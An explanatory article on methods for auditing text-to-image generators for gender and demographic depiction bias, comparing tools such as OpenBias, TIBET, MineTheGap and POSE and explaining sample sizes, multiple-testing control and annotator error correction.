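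Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may add its own associations. They asked three students whether 20 neutral images for each subject seemed more male or female, and the answers agreed moderately with the automatic scores overall. The students judged 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images to be more male, a wider gap than the 75% and 40% for careers and family. The automatic test, however, found no significant difference for science and arts. With so few images and raters, it isn't clear whether the students or the test was right, but a small effect size doesn't prove that people would see no stereotype.

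### Choosing between the methods

Each method suits a different purpose:

| Audit | Cues | Does the prompt name the group? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Smiles, downward pitch | No, gender is read from the image | Low per image | Differences between jobs can look like differences between genders |
| Weinmann and colleagues | Smile strength, face size, sideways tilt | Yes | Low per image, with some checks by hand | Needs a clearly visible face |
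| Zhang and colleagues | 15 items of clothing | Yes | High with human labels | A generator that draws few of the items can seem fair |
| Wu and colleagues | Objects, overall layout | Yes, with a neutral version | Moderate, but needs many images | Rare objects can get extreme scores |
| Wang and colleagues | None named, only overall similarity | Only in the comparison images | Low | Can't identify the visible cue |

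The facial measurements are easy to make and interpret for a generator that mostly produces portraits. Object counts are more useful for scenes. An association test is best as a quick first check, because a high score helps the auditor decide where to look but not what to correct. All of these methods also require the software or people doing the labelling to be equally accurate for women and men, which the auditor has to check separately.

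Even a careful combination of these measurements could miss the difference between an image of a male chef cooking and one of a female chef posing. If both smile equally and hold their heads straight, the facial measurements will match. The clothing list includes hats and uniforms but not knives. An object detector will find a knife in both images, whether it is in the man's hand or on the counter beside the woman. The association test may respond to the difference in posture, but its score won't identify posture as the cause.

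The auditor can add "is holding a tool" to the list only after thinking of it, and tools and idle poses differ by occupation. Other differences may appear only in newer generators. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* reports that people's ages are more uniform in images from newer models, and none of the lists above includes age.

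## Finding cues that nobody listed

An auditor who doesn't know which cues to look for can use a model to suggest them. A language model can suggest possible biases from the prompt before the generator produces any images, or a vision-language model can find cues by describing the finished images. Only an audit that finds its cues in the images has a fully open vocabulary. Using the prompt alone is the older and simpler method, but it tends to miss the kinds of cue that make up depiction bias.

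### Guessing from the prompt

*OpenBias* (2024) describes a three-step method that starts from a set of captions, such as those in COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. A language model reads each caption and proposes possible biases, each with a question and a short list of answers. For "a chef standing in a kitchen", it might propose the question "What is the gender of the chef?" with the answers "male" and "female". The software drops any question that the caption already answers. The generator then makes ten images for each caption, and a vision-language model picks one of the listed answers for every image.

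The severity score is based on *H*, the same 0-to-1 entropy that OpenAI used for GPT-4o:

severity = 1 − *H*

A score of 0 means all the answers are equally common, and 1 means every image gets the same answer. If nine of ten chefs are men, *H* is 0.47 and the severity is 0.53. Under this formula, an even split counts as fair, which suits gender better than many other details. A generator that puts glasses on half its chefs gets a lower severity than one that puts them on a fifth, whatever proportion of real chefs wear glasses.

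*OpenBias* reports that its results agree with human judgement and with earlier methods that used fixed lists. A follow-up, *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024), also examines how individual words in a prompt influence the bias.

*TIBET*, by Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), also relies on a language model's guesses, but tests them by changing the prompt. For "a philosopher", GPT-3.5 suggested gender, culture, race, age, attire, physical appearance and facial expression. It then wrote alternative prompts that each changed one of these attributes, such as one for a Native American philosopher. Stable Diffusion made 48 images for each prompt, including the original. A vision-language model captioned the images and answered questions about the suggested attributes, and software counted the words in its answers.

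The comparison adds up how much the two sets of words overlap:

association = sum of the smaller frequencies / sum of the larger frequencies

Here is an invented example with four words:

| Word | "A philosopher" | "A female philosopher" | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| beard | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| book | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| smile | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
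| Total | | | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The association is 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21. If "a male philosopher" scores 0.81, the default is much closer to the male version. Chinchure and colleagues combine these scores into one number. They take the scores' average distance from the mean (0.30 here), divide it by the largest possible value (0.50), and take the square root, which gives 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their real test, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mostly "Greek" philosophers, and culture, gender and facial expression had the highest scores. The auditor can use the word lists to see which words produced each score.

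Chinchure and colleagues also checked the guesses against people's opinions. For each of 100 prompts, five crowdworkers saw ten possible biases, some suggested by GPT-3.5 for that prompt and the rest chosen at random, and marked the ones that might apply. They agreed with 90% of GPT-3.5's suggestions. GPT-3.5 had suggested 87% of the common social biases they marked, such as gender and age, but only 54% of all the biases they marked. Since the 54% includes the common biases, the rate for the remaining cues must be lower. The crowdworkers could only choose from the ten biases listed, so these rates don't account for cues that were left off the list.

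Both methods are designed mainly to test defaults. TIBET generates images of male and female philosophers, but its score compares each set with the default, not with the other set. Chakraborty and colleagues criticise both methods for looking at which attributes vary among the people a prompt produces, not how the generator shows a person whose gender is already fixed. GPT-3.5's suggestions for "a philosopher" and "a computer programmer" include clothing, but neither list includes posture, gaze or activity. An auditor using TIBET would probably not learn that the woman chef is posing unless the captions happened to mention it.

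### Searching for revealing prompts

OpenBias and TIBET also need someone to supply the prompts. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks the best candidates and varies them. A language model, Llama 3.1, writes 15 prompts of up to eight words, and the generator makes 15 images for each. Software scores the prompts for bias. Llama then writes two new prompts based on each of the five most biased, so that "a doctor" might lead to "a nurse", and adds five unrelated ones to keep the search from narrowing too soon. These 15 prompts start the next cycle. Cohen and colleagues ran 50 such searches for each of four generators.

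To score a prompt, Llama writes 15 more detailed versions of it, such as "a female doctor" or "a doctor in a busy emergency room". Together they stand in for the variety that a person might expect. CLIP measures the similarity between every version and every image. The software then finds the best-matching image for each version and the best-matching version for each image. A version without a good match describes something that the generator failed to draw, while an image without one shows something that Llama didn't anticipate. The score is

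bias score = (*a* + *b*) / 2*m*

where *a* is the fourth-lowest of the best matches for the versions, *b* is the fourth-lowest for the images, and *m* is the average similarity of all the pairs. A lower score means more bias. The best searches reached scores of about 1.02, which means that even the closest image to a neglected version was hardly a better match than an average pair.

The auditor can also use the poorly matched versions to find what the images lack. For "a photo of a doctor", one of these was the version with a female doctor, because the generator FLUX.1 Schnell drew no female doctors. The other three generators each drew at least one woman, but their images lacked other things, such as a patient or an emergency room.

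Cohen and colleagues tested the score by ranking 40 occupations from most to least biased and comparing the ranking with each occupation's gender imbalance in American labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for OpenBias. That lead depends on CLIP, since the correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62 with two other embedding models.

In a separate study, people compared images from a prompt found by the search with images from a random prompt and chose the less biased set. A majority judged the search's set less biased in only 4 of 40 comparisons. The size of the difference in scores correlated with people's choices at 0.71. This figure is probably a little too high, because the fourth-lowest match was also the setting that agreed best with the same people's answers.

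Cohen and colleagues then ran OpenBias on prompts that their own score had marked as biased and showed several that it overlooked:

| Prompt | What OpenBias considered | What the images lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it | The person's gender, age and activity, though no person was visible | Other locations, or a child |
| A young boy with face paint all over his face | Paint colour, gender and age | Designs such as a tiger's stripes |
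| A person wears purple and black striped socks | Whether the socks were purple or black | Anything except the socks |
| A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket | The animal and the basket material, both dropped because the prompt states them | Other surroundings, such as a rustic cabin |

In each case, the language model had proposed a reasonable-sounding question about the words of the prompt, but the images were alike in some other respect. Of these examples, the socks are closest to depiction bias, because the problem is the framing.

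The search mostly found a lack of variety rather than stereotyped associations. The missing details were most often about the setting, followed by nature. One generator, for example, always put a playing dog on grass. When Cohen and colleagues told Llama to focus on people, the search found demographic skews. FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light hair.

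The search works with any score. As a demonstration, Cohen and colleagues used it to find prompts that produce mostly red, green or blue images. An auditor could therefore search for the prompts with the largest difference between women and men in matched pairs, though Cohen and colleagues did not try this.

### Describing people without naming their gender

POSE, an audit by Chakraborty and colleagues, draws its cues from the generated images. They ran it on four generators with downloadable weights: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. They chose 20 occupations, ranging from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). For each occupation, each generator made 50 matched pairs of a man and a woman, and the audit drew its cues from these pairs. Each generator also made 50 men and 50 women from a reference prompt with no occupation.

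Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, described each image under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects. It was instructed to describe only what was visible, to call the subject "the person", and not to mention gender, race, age or attractiveness or judge personality, competence or warmth. Without these rules, Gemini might describe the same folded arms as confident on a man and friendly on a woman, and the audit would then measure Gemini's stereotypes. The rules reduce this risk but can't remove it, because Gemini can still see the person's gender.

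Under each heading, Gemini also listed between four and ten short observations, such as "not looking at camera". Software removed any gendered words and grouped phrases with similar meanings, while keeping opposites such as "holding a tool" and "not holding a tool" apart. It kept a group of phrases if they applied to at least 8% of the images of men, or of women, in an occupation. This left between 533 and 599 concepts for each generator. (Anyone repeating the audit will need to settle how similar two phrases must be, because the main text gives a threshold of 0.85 for this step and the supplement gives 0.70.)

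Chakraborty and colleagues fixed this vocabulary before they compared women with men, which gives much the same protection as choosing the cues in advance. Some differences could still be due to chance, but nobody chose a concept because of the difference it showed.

Free descriptions are useful for discovering concepts but bad for counting them, because a description may leave out a watch that is visible in the image. In a second pass, Gemini therefore labeled each image yes or no for every listed concept that applied to the occupation.

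Other software provided measurements that didn't depend on Gemini. An object detector drew boxes around tools and other objects, and a pose estimator located the wrists. The software enlarged each box slightly and counted the object as held if a wrist was inside. The older object counts didn't check whether objects were held. The pose estimator also provided the angle of the head, and a separate classifier estimated each person's age.

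In 81% of images, Gemini and the detectors agreed on whether the person was holding something, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They agreed much better on whether the head was tilted down. Chakraborty and colleagues could not confirm whether the person was leaning over the work, partly because the hips were out of the picture in a third of the images, so they did not use the torso measurement as evidence.

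A second vision-language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about a sample of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The main differences between women and men were all in the same direction as in Gemini's answers, but some differed greatly in size. For example, women were performing a task less often than men by 6 percentage points in Gemini's answers and 19 in Claude's. No people labelled the images, so it's unclear which figure is closer to what a human viewer would report. The direction of POSE's results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

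### One score from hundreds of cues

POSE sorts its concepts into three groups. The first, structure, covers activity, gaze, body position, framing and objects. The second, presentation, covers expression, clothing and jewellery. The third covers hair length, facial hair and cosmetics, which don't count as depiction bias because they mark the requested gender.

To summarise a whole group of cues, Chakraborty and colleagues give every image a stereotype score:

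score = *z*₁*u*₁ + *z*₂*u*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*u*ₙ

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations the image is above or below the average for one cue. Each *u* is a weight that shows how strongly the generator associates that cue with women. To find the weights, the software subtracts men's average from women's average for every cue, then divides all the differences by the same number so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. A high score means the image shows a person the way this generator usually shows women, whoever the person is.

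The averages and weights for chefs come only from the other 19 occupations. If the chefs were included, a chance difference among them would help define the stereotype and then raise their scores.

Suppose there are only two cues. In the other occupations, women average 0.3 standard deviations lower than men on performing a task and 0.4 higher on looking at the camera. Dividing both by 0.5 gives weights of −0.6 and 0.8:

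| | Performing a task | Looking at the camera | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Woman chef | −1 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Man chef | 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 |

The gap for this pair is 2.4. The auditor averages the gaps over all the pairs of chefs and divides the average by the standard deviation of the gaps, so an average gap of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives an effect size of 0.6. If the generator shows women and men the same way, the effect size is 0.

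This score can miss some differences. A cue that appears in only one occupation, such as a judge's gavel, can't get a useful weight from the other occupations. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a generator that sometimes shows only the man working and sometimes only the woman could score close to 0. POSE therefore also reports the difference for each cue separately, after subtracting the difference found with the reference prompt.

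### Men working and women posing

The effect sizes for all four generators were well above zero:

| Generator | Structure | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 1.47 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 1.59 |

In every generator, women were less likely than men to be performing a task or looking down at their work. They were more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a gavel. They also had watches and glasses more often, though nothing in the prompt called for them. Women smiled more and furrowed their brows less. The main differences were in the same direction across all the generators.

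PixArt-Σ had the strongest pattern, showing the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. For every generator, the average structure score leaned the same way in all 20 occupations, but the evidence was clear in only 12 to 19 of them, depending on the generator.

The structure gap tended to be larger in occupations where women are rare. Its rank correlation with the share of women in the real workforce was between −0.40 and −0.65, and was statistically significant for three of the four generators. These correlations are fairly imprecise because they are based on only 20 occupations. They are consistent with the idea that generators produce portraits of, say, women electricians because the training data has fewer pictures of them at work, but POSE doesn't examine training data.

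Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the job causes the difference in posture, because they found no such difference when the prompt named no job. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledge, the gaps in working and posing are zero "by construction" in plain portraits. The angle of the head is better evidence, since people can look down in any picture, and that difference also appeared only when the prompt named a job. Bare shoulders, by contrast, were much more common on women in plain portraits, but the difference disappeared when people wore work clothes.

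Age was the most consistent difference. Across the four generators and 20 occupations, women looked younger than men on average in 79 of the 80 combinations. The average gap for each generator ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, and PixArt-Σ made female janitors look almost 24 years younger than male janitors. Women looked younger even when the prompt didn't mention a job. In three generators, the gap was larger for better-paid jobs such as lawyer, doctor and executive.

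A classifier estimated these ages, and its estimates for women may be lower than people's would be. A constant error like this could explain some of the average gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grows with pay.

The occupations with the largest gaps differed between generators. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked the occupations by structure score, the correlations between generators were only 0.04 to 0.45. An auditor who finds a large gap for veterinarians in PixArt-Σ therefore can't assume that FLUX.1-dev has the same problem, even though both generally show men working and women posing.

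POSE covered only two genders and used one English prompt template, occupations as defined in the United States, and one person per image. It also did not test the leading commercial systems, so the evidence for this pattern so far comes from generators well behind the ones most people use. The measurements need only finished images, so an auditor could apply them to GPT Image 2.5 or Nano Banana 2.1, using more images to make up for the lack of a shared seed.

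### Looking inside the generator

Several of the same researchers had already built BiasMap, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe as using cross-attention to locate hidden demographic associations in a generator. Many diffusion models use cross-attention to link words to parts of the picture. At each step, the network calculates how strongly every word in the prompt should affect each region of the image, and software can display the result as one map per word. If the map for "woman" regularly covers the same regions as the map for "nurse", and the map for "man" doesn't, the network may have linked "woman" with "nurse".

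An auditor can only read these maps while the network is running, which requires the model's weights and the code that runs them. A commercial service returns only the finished image. BiasMap also depends on an older network design called a UNet. Of the four generators in the POSE study, it could run only on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev process words and pieces of the image together, so they have no separate cross-attention step to read.

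An auditor can use maps to find pairs of words that deserve attention. But an overlap between "woman" and "chef" wouldn't show whether the chef is cooking or posing, so someone would still have to look at the pictures.

### Helping people to look

A person can recognise a meaningful cue that a language model would never suggest, but people lose track when there are hundreds of images. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing five people who had experience auditing AI. The interviewees usually just looked at the pictures, typically about ten at a time. Some also used a vision-language model, which one of them estimated was right about 90% of the time.

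Vipera is an interactive tool that organises this work around a tree of what the images contain. After the auditor enters a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies the main objects in four randomly chosen images. The tree might have a foreground branch containing "doctor" and a background branch containing "office". The auditor can attach any question to an object, such as the doctor's gender or whether the doctor is holding a stethoscope. GPT-5 mini then labels all the images, and a bar chart of the results appears on the tree. Pointing at a bar highlights the images it counts, so the auditor can check and correct their labels.

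Vipera can also pick out two images that differ noticeably and propose the difference as something to count across the whole set. This seems well suited to matched pairs, where a difference in posture might otherwise go unnoticed. The tool can also suggest a related prompt, for example by replacing "doctor" with "nurse", and it copies the existing questions so that the auditor can compare the results.

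Huang and colleagues tested the tool with 20 students and 4 expert auditors, who examined images from Stable Diffusion XL for 15 minutes with each of three versions. Everyone began with a basic version that had neither the tree nor the suggestions. Half then used a version with only the tree, half used one with only the suggestions, and everyone finished with the full tool. Huang and colleagues report that people explored more prompts, images and criteria with both kinds of help, and had a lower average workload.

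Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the full tool always came last and participants could reuse their earlier prompts. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the full tool might have judged the basic one by what it lacked. The study measured how widely people searched, but it couldn't measure what share of Stable Diffusion XL's biases they found, because nobody had a complete list.

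### Testing detectors against a known answer

Researchers can get a complete list of cues by planting an association in a generator on purpose. They then know which detail should appear with which prompt, so they can count how often a detector finds it. In 2023, *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues) compared four generators with versions deliberately altered to be biased.

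Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, used 17 planted associations to compare their own detector with OpenBias. Some concerned gender, race or age, but most were small visible details, such as doctors who wore bandanas or presidents with red ties. Their detector gives a vision-language model the prompt and three, five or ten images, and asks which unrequested details appear unusually often. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each detector had found the planted detail. The table shows the percentage of correct results:

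| Planted detail | OpenBias | AutoDebias, 3 images | AutoDebias, 5 images | AutoDebias, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race or age | 46.6 | 82.4 | 91.2 | 98.7 |
| Hairstyle | – | 58.8 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Headwear | 15.6 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 96.2 |
| Facial features | – | 58.9 | 53.3 | 73.0 |
| Accessories | – | 60.4 | 85.2 | 97.1 |
| Average | 31.1 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 91.6 |

The averages aren't directly comparable, because the one for OpenBias covers only two of the five categories. On those two, AutoDebias averages 97% with ten images, so its lead is larger than the averages suggest. More images helped in most categories. Facial features, which included moustaches and blue eyes, remained the hardest, perhaps because they take up so little of the picture.

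The test was easier than a real audit in several ways. The planted details appeared in nearly 90% of the altered generators' images, and human annotators then selected images that clearly showed them. For each category, the detector examined several overlapping groups of images and kept the strongest result. The test also needs images with no planted association, because a detector that listed everything in the images would find all 17 details but also raise many false alarms.

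AutoDebias flags a detail only if its share of the images is more than 60 percentage points above the expected share, so with ten images the detail must appear in at least seven. Depiction bias is usually much weaker than this. If women chefs posed in 60% of images and men chefs in 40%, AutoDebias would not flag posing in either set.

The planted details also linked a prompt to an object or a feature, not to a difference between two groups. A more relevant test for an audit like POSE would use a generator with a known, moderate difference in how it depicts women and men in the same job. Chakraborty and colleagues did not run such a test, so there is no estimate of how many real differences POSE misses.

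## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Besides missing real differences, an audit can report false ones. Suppose 55% of an auditor's images of male chefs show them working, compared with 45% of the images of female chefs. The generator may be biased, but the gap could also be due to chance variation between random seeds, or to labelling software that recognises work less reliably when a woman is doing it. The auditor needs to rule out both before reporting the gap as a finding.

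### How many images to make

The number of images depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the groups don't really differ, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. Each group then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

images, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares that the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For shares of 60% and 40%, the formula gives

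7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 94.2

or about 95 images per group. For 55% and 45%, the answer is about 390. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

Matched pairs reduce these numbers. If the two results in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 48 pairs to tell 60% from 40% and 195 to tell 55% from 45%. This reduction applies only if the auditor also analyzes the results pair by pair. The auditor won't know the correlation in advance, so it makes sense to estimate it from a small trial run.

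Measuring how much a job adds to a gap takes more images than measuring the gap alone, because the auditor subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. If the gap in the reference images is equally uncertain, every set of images has to be about twice as large to reach the same precision.

Chakraborty and colleagues made 50 pairs per occupation. For a yes-or-no cue that applies to about half the images, the smallest gap that 50 pairs can reliably detect is roughly 19 to 27 points, depending on the correlation. With all 1,000 pairs from the 20 occupations, it is 4 to 6 points. This is one reason to trust their overall pattern more than their results for any particular occupation.

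### Many cues, many false alarms

An auditor who checks 100 cues in 20 occupations makes 2,000 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 100 of those tests will give false alarms even if the generator treats women and men alike. Some of the false alarms will fit a stereotype by chance, and a report that showed only those would make a fair generator look biased.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A gap then counts as real only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 40,000 tries. This removes false differences, but the auditor also loses many real ones. A common compromise is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

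The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the tests by *p*-value, the chance of a gap at least as large if the groups don't differ. The limit for each test is 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the last test in the ranking that is within its limit, and reports it and all those above it. Here is an invented example with five tests:

| Rank | Cue | *p*-value | Limit |
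|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding a tool | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Looking at the camera | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Smiling | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Wearing a hat | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Standing by a window | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The auditor reports the first three. The hat would have passed an ordinary test at the 5% level.

Chakraborty and colleagues applied this procedure to the differences that an occupation added in posture, gaze, activity, framing and objects. They found 51 significant differences in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 288 in FLUX.1-dev, 561 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 823 in PixArt-Σ. Many of these overlap, since a person who is posing is usually also idle and not holding a tool, so PixArt-Σ has far fewer than 823 separate problems.

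The auditor can also look for differences in one set of images and then test them on a new set. Suppose the first set produces 100 false alarms and 60 real differences. If the auditor repeats those 160 tests with new seeds, about five of the false alarms will be significant again, and only two or three of those will point in the same direction as before. With 80% power, about 48 of the real differences will be significant again. The new images give a better estimate of each difference's size, because the differences that stood out the first time did so partly by luck. An auditor who repeats the tests every month also has to allow for those extra tests.

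### The noise floor

A noise floor is the difference an audit measures when no real difference exists. To measure it, the auditor generates two independent sets of images of the same group, such as two sets of women chefs, and compares them as if one set showed men. Any difference between them is due to chance.

When Chakraborty and colleagues paired independent images of the same gender, their stereotype score had a noise floor of 0.00 for all four generators, compared with real effect sizes of 0.42 to 0.83, because chance differences in opposite directions cancelled out. They can't cancel in a score that ignores direction, such as the clothing score from Zhang and colleagues, which averages the sizes of the gaps. With 80 images of each gender, as in that audit, a perfectly fair generator that put each of 15 items of clothing on 10% of women and 10% of men would still score about 0.04 on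 average. The real floor is probably a little lower, because some items are much rarer than others, but the published scores for open prompts were only 0.02 to 0.07, so chance could account for much of them.

With matched pairs, the auditor can estimate the floor without making new images. If gender has no effect, the difference between the woman and the man in a pair is as likely to be positive as negative. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random, recalculated their total, and repeated this 300 times to see what totals chance alone would produce.

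### When the annotator creates the gap

More images reduce the effect of chance but don't correct an annotator's mistakes. Suppose half the women and half the men in a set are smiling, but the smile detector works better on women:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Really smiling | 50% | 50% |
| Smiles that the detector finds | 95% | 80% |
| Other faces that it labels as smiling | 5% | 5% |
| Measured share smiling | 50% | 42.5% |

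The measured share comes from

measured = true × hit rate + (1 − true) × false-alarm rate

so for men it is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425. The detector has created a gap of 7.5 points. With about 700 images per group, this false gap would usually be statistically significant.

If the auditor knows both error rates for each group, the formula also works in reverse:

true = (measured − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

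For the men, this gives (0.425 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.5, the correct answer.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) based a correction on the same relationship and tested it on thousands of generated faces that crowdworkers had labelled. With a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimated share of women among faces from the generator StyleGAN2 was off by 4.98% of its true value. The correction reduced this error to 0.62%. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, it reduced the error from 9.14% to 0.05%.

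Teo and colleagues point out that some published debiasing methods reported improvements of less than 3%, smaller than these errors. But if a classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on two generators, much of the error cancels when an auditor compares them. The errors don't cancel when the auditor compares women and men if the classifier is more accurate for one group.

Classifiers have long been less accurate for some groups than for others. Balestri cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, in which commercial classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven gender detectors with human labels for 6,000 images from three generators. Two annotators labelled the images independently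 and then settled their disagreements. All seven detectors were less accurate on women than on men.

The table shows four of the seven, plus a detector that Lyu and colleagues built themselves. The last column is the error in the measured gender imbalance of one generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0:

| Detector | Correct on men | Correct on women | Clear images kept | Error in imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
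| CLIP | 97% | 90% | 100% | −5% |
| CLIP, confident answers only | 99.7% | 94% | 19% | +27% |
| FairFace | 99% | 88% | 98% | −6% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 81% | 99% | −3% |
| Face detection, then CLIP | 99% | 92% | 98% | −0.5% |

Keeping only CLIP's confident answers made the labels more accurate but the audit worse, because it threw away four fifths of the usable images. MiVOLO came close to the right total even though it labelled nearly one woman in five as a man. Its errors on individual prompts were about twice as large as FairFace's, so some must have cancelled out in the total. An auditor should check accuracy for each group and prompt as well as overall.

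About 12% of the images could not be clearly labeled by gender, for instance because they showed several people or no face. Without a separate step to find these images, CLIP assigned a gender to all of them.

Labels for race and small objects can be much worse. In *EquiSteer* (2026), Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with GPT-4o's. Of the people GPT-4o labelled white, CLIP also labelled white only 26% in images from the generator SDXL and 5% in those from SANA-1.5, often labelling the others Latino or Asian. As a result, SDXL's racial imbalance was 0.145 by CLIP's labels but 0.243 by GPT-4o's, on a scale where 0 is an even mix. CLIP also found only 48% of the glasses in SDXL's images, while another model, BLIP-VQA, found 97%.

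CLIP did far better in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), with over 99% accuracy on gender and about 95% on race. DeepFace, the classifier that Balestri used, scored 93% and 88%. But the 1,832 faces in this test came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", and the researchers used the group named in the prompt as the correct answer. A generator probably draws people with more typical features when the prompt names their race, which would make them easier to classify. The classifiers also had fewer racial groups to choose from. An auditor should therefore test the annotator on images like those in the audit.

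CLIP may also share the generator's biases, because both learn from captioned web images. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M predicted CLIP's gender bias about as well as it predicted Stable Diffusion's.

Vision-language models are even riskier when the question asks them to judge character. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested them with questions about positive and negative traits. The models gave a higher than average probability of "yes" for people with the three darkest skin tones on the Monk scale on more than 80% of the negative traits. "Is the person holding a knife?" is therefore a much safer question than "Does the person look aggressive?"

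A model can misjudge even a visible expression if it relies on a shortcut. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tests for one such shortcut by comparing models' emotion labels for faces with and without visible teeth. If a generator shows women's teeth more often than men's, a detector that treats visible teeth as a sign of happiness will exaggerate the difference in smiling.

### Who labels the images

To validate an annotator, the auditor has people label a random sample of images from each group without seeing the software's answers. The auditor then calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately for women and men. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing a 95% hit rate from an 80% one takes about 75 images of smiling women and 75 of smiling men.

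People make uneven errors too. *EquiSteer* used two annotators from the researchers' own laboratory, who agreed almost perfectly on gender and glasses but on only about 80% of the labels for race. GPT-4o matched one of them about 95% of the time and the other about 84%, so its "correct" answers partly reflect one person's view. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), readers who tried to name the emotion in short written descriptions of events were wrong 27.8% of the time when a man had written the description and 23.6% when a woman had. The gap may not be the same for faces, but it shows that human labels can be less accurate for one group than for another.

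It is hard to hide the person's gender from labellers, even by giving them a written description with all the gendered words removed. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) found that the remaining details still suggest a gender, based on 304 Americans' ratings of 316 descriptions of physical features.

The choice of labellers matters most when the question is whether an image is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each of 1,000 generated images together with its prompt. Women tended to give higher harm scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than white raters, but the differences were modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would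 mean no difference.

Small differences like this can still change the verdict on a particular image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared panels from one ethnic group with panels of everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the other panel would probably have passed. The researchers had chosen images that people disagreed about, so the numbers would be lower for ordinary output.

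### Supported, violated or inconclusive

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a generator is fair, because the audit may have been too small to detect one. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a rule that distinguishes a fair generator from an audit that was too small. The guidance scale, λ, sets how strongly the prompt affects the image, and changing it can also change who appears.

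Their audit gives each image a score from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine), averages the scores at each guidance scale, and takes the distance from 0.5. The largest distance at any scale is the gap. The margin of error is

ε = √[ln(2*K* / α) / (2*N*)]

where *K* is the number of guidance scales, *N* is the number of images at each, and α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true gap. With eight scales, 1,000 images at each and α = 0.10, ε is 0.05. The auditor also decides in advance how large a gap to tolerate, in this case 0.10. There are three possible conclusions:

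- Fairness is supported if the whole interval, from the gap minus ε to the gap plus ε, is at or below 0.10.
- The audit has detected a violation if the whole interval is above 0.10.
- The result is inconclusive if the interval includes values on both sides.

Rahman and colleagues applied the rule to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without a debiasing method called StayFair:

| Prompt | Without StayFair | With StayFair |
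|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468, violation | 0.162 to 0.263, violation |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506, violation | 0.338 to 0.439, violation |
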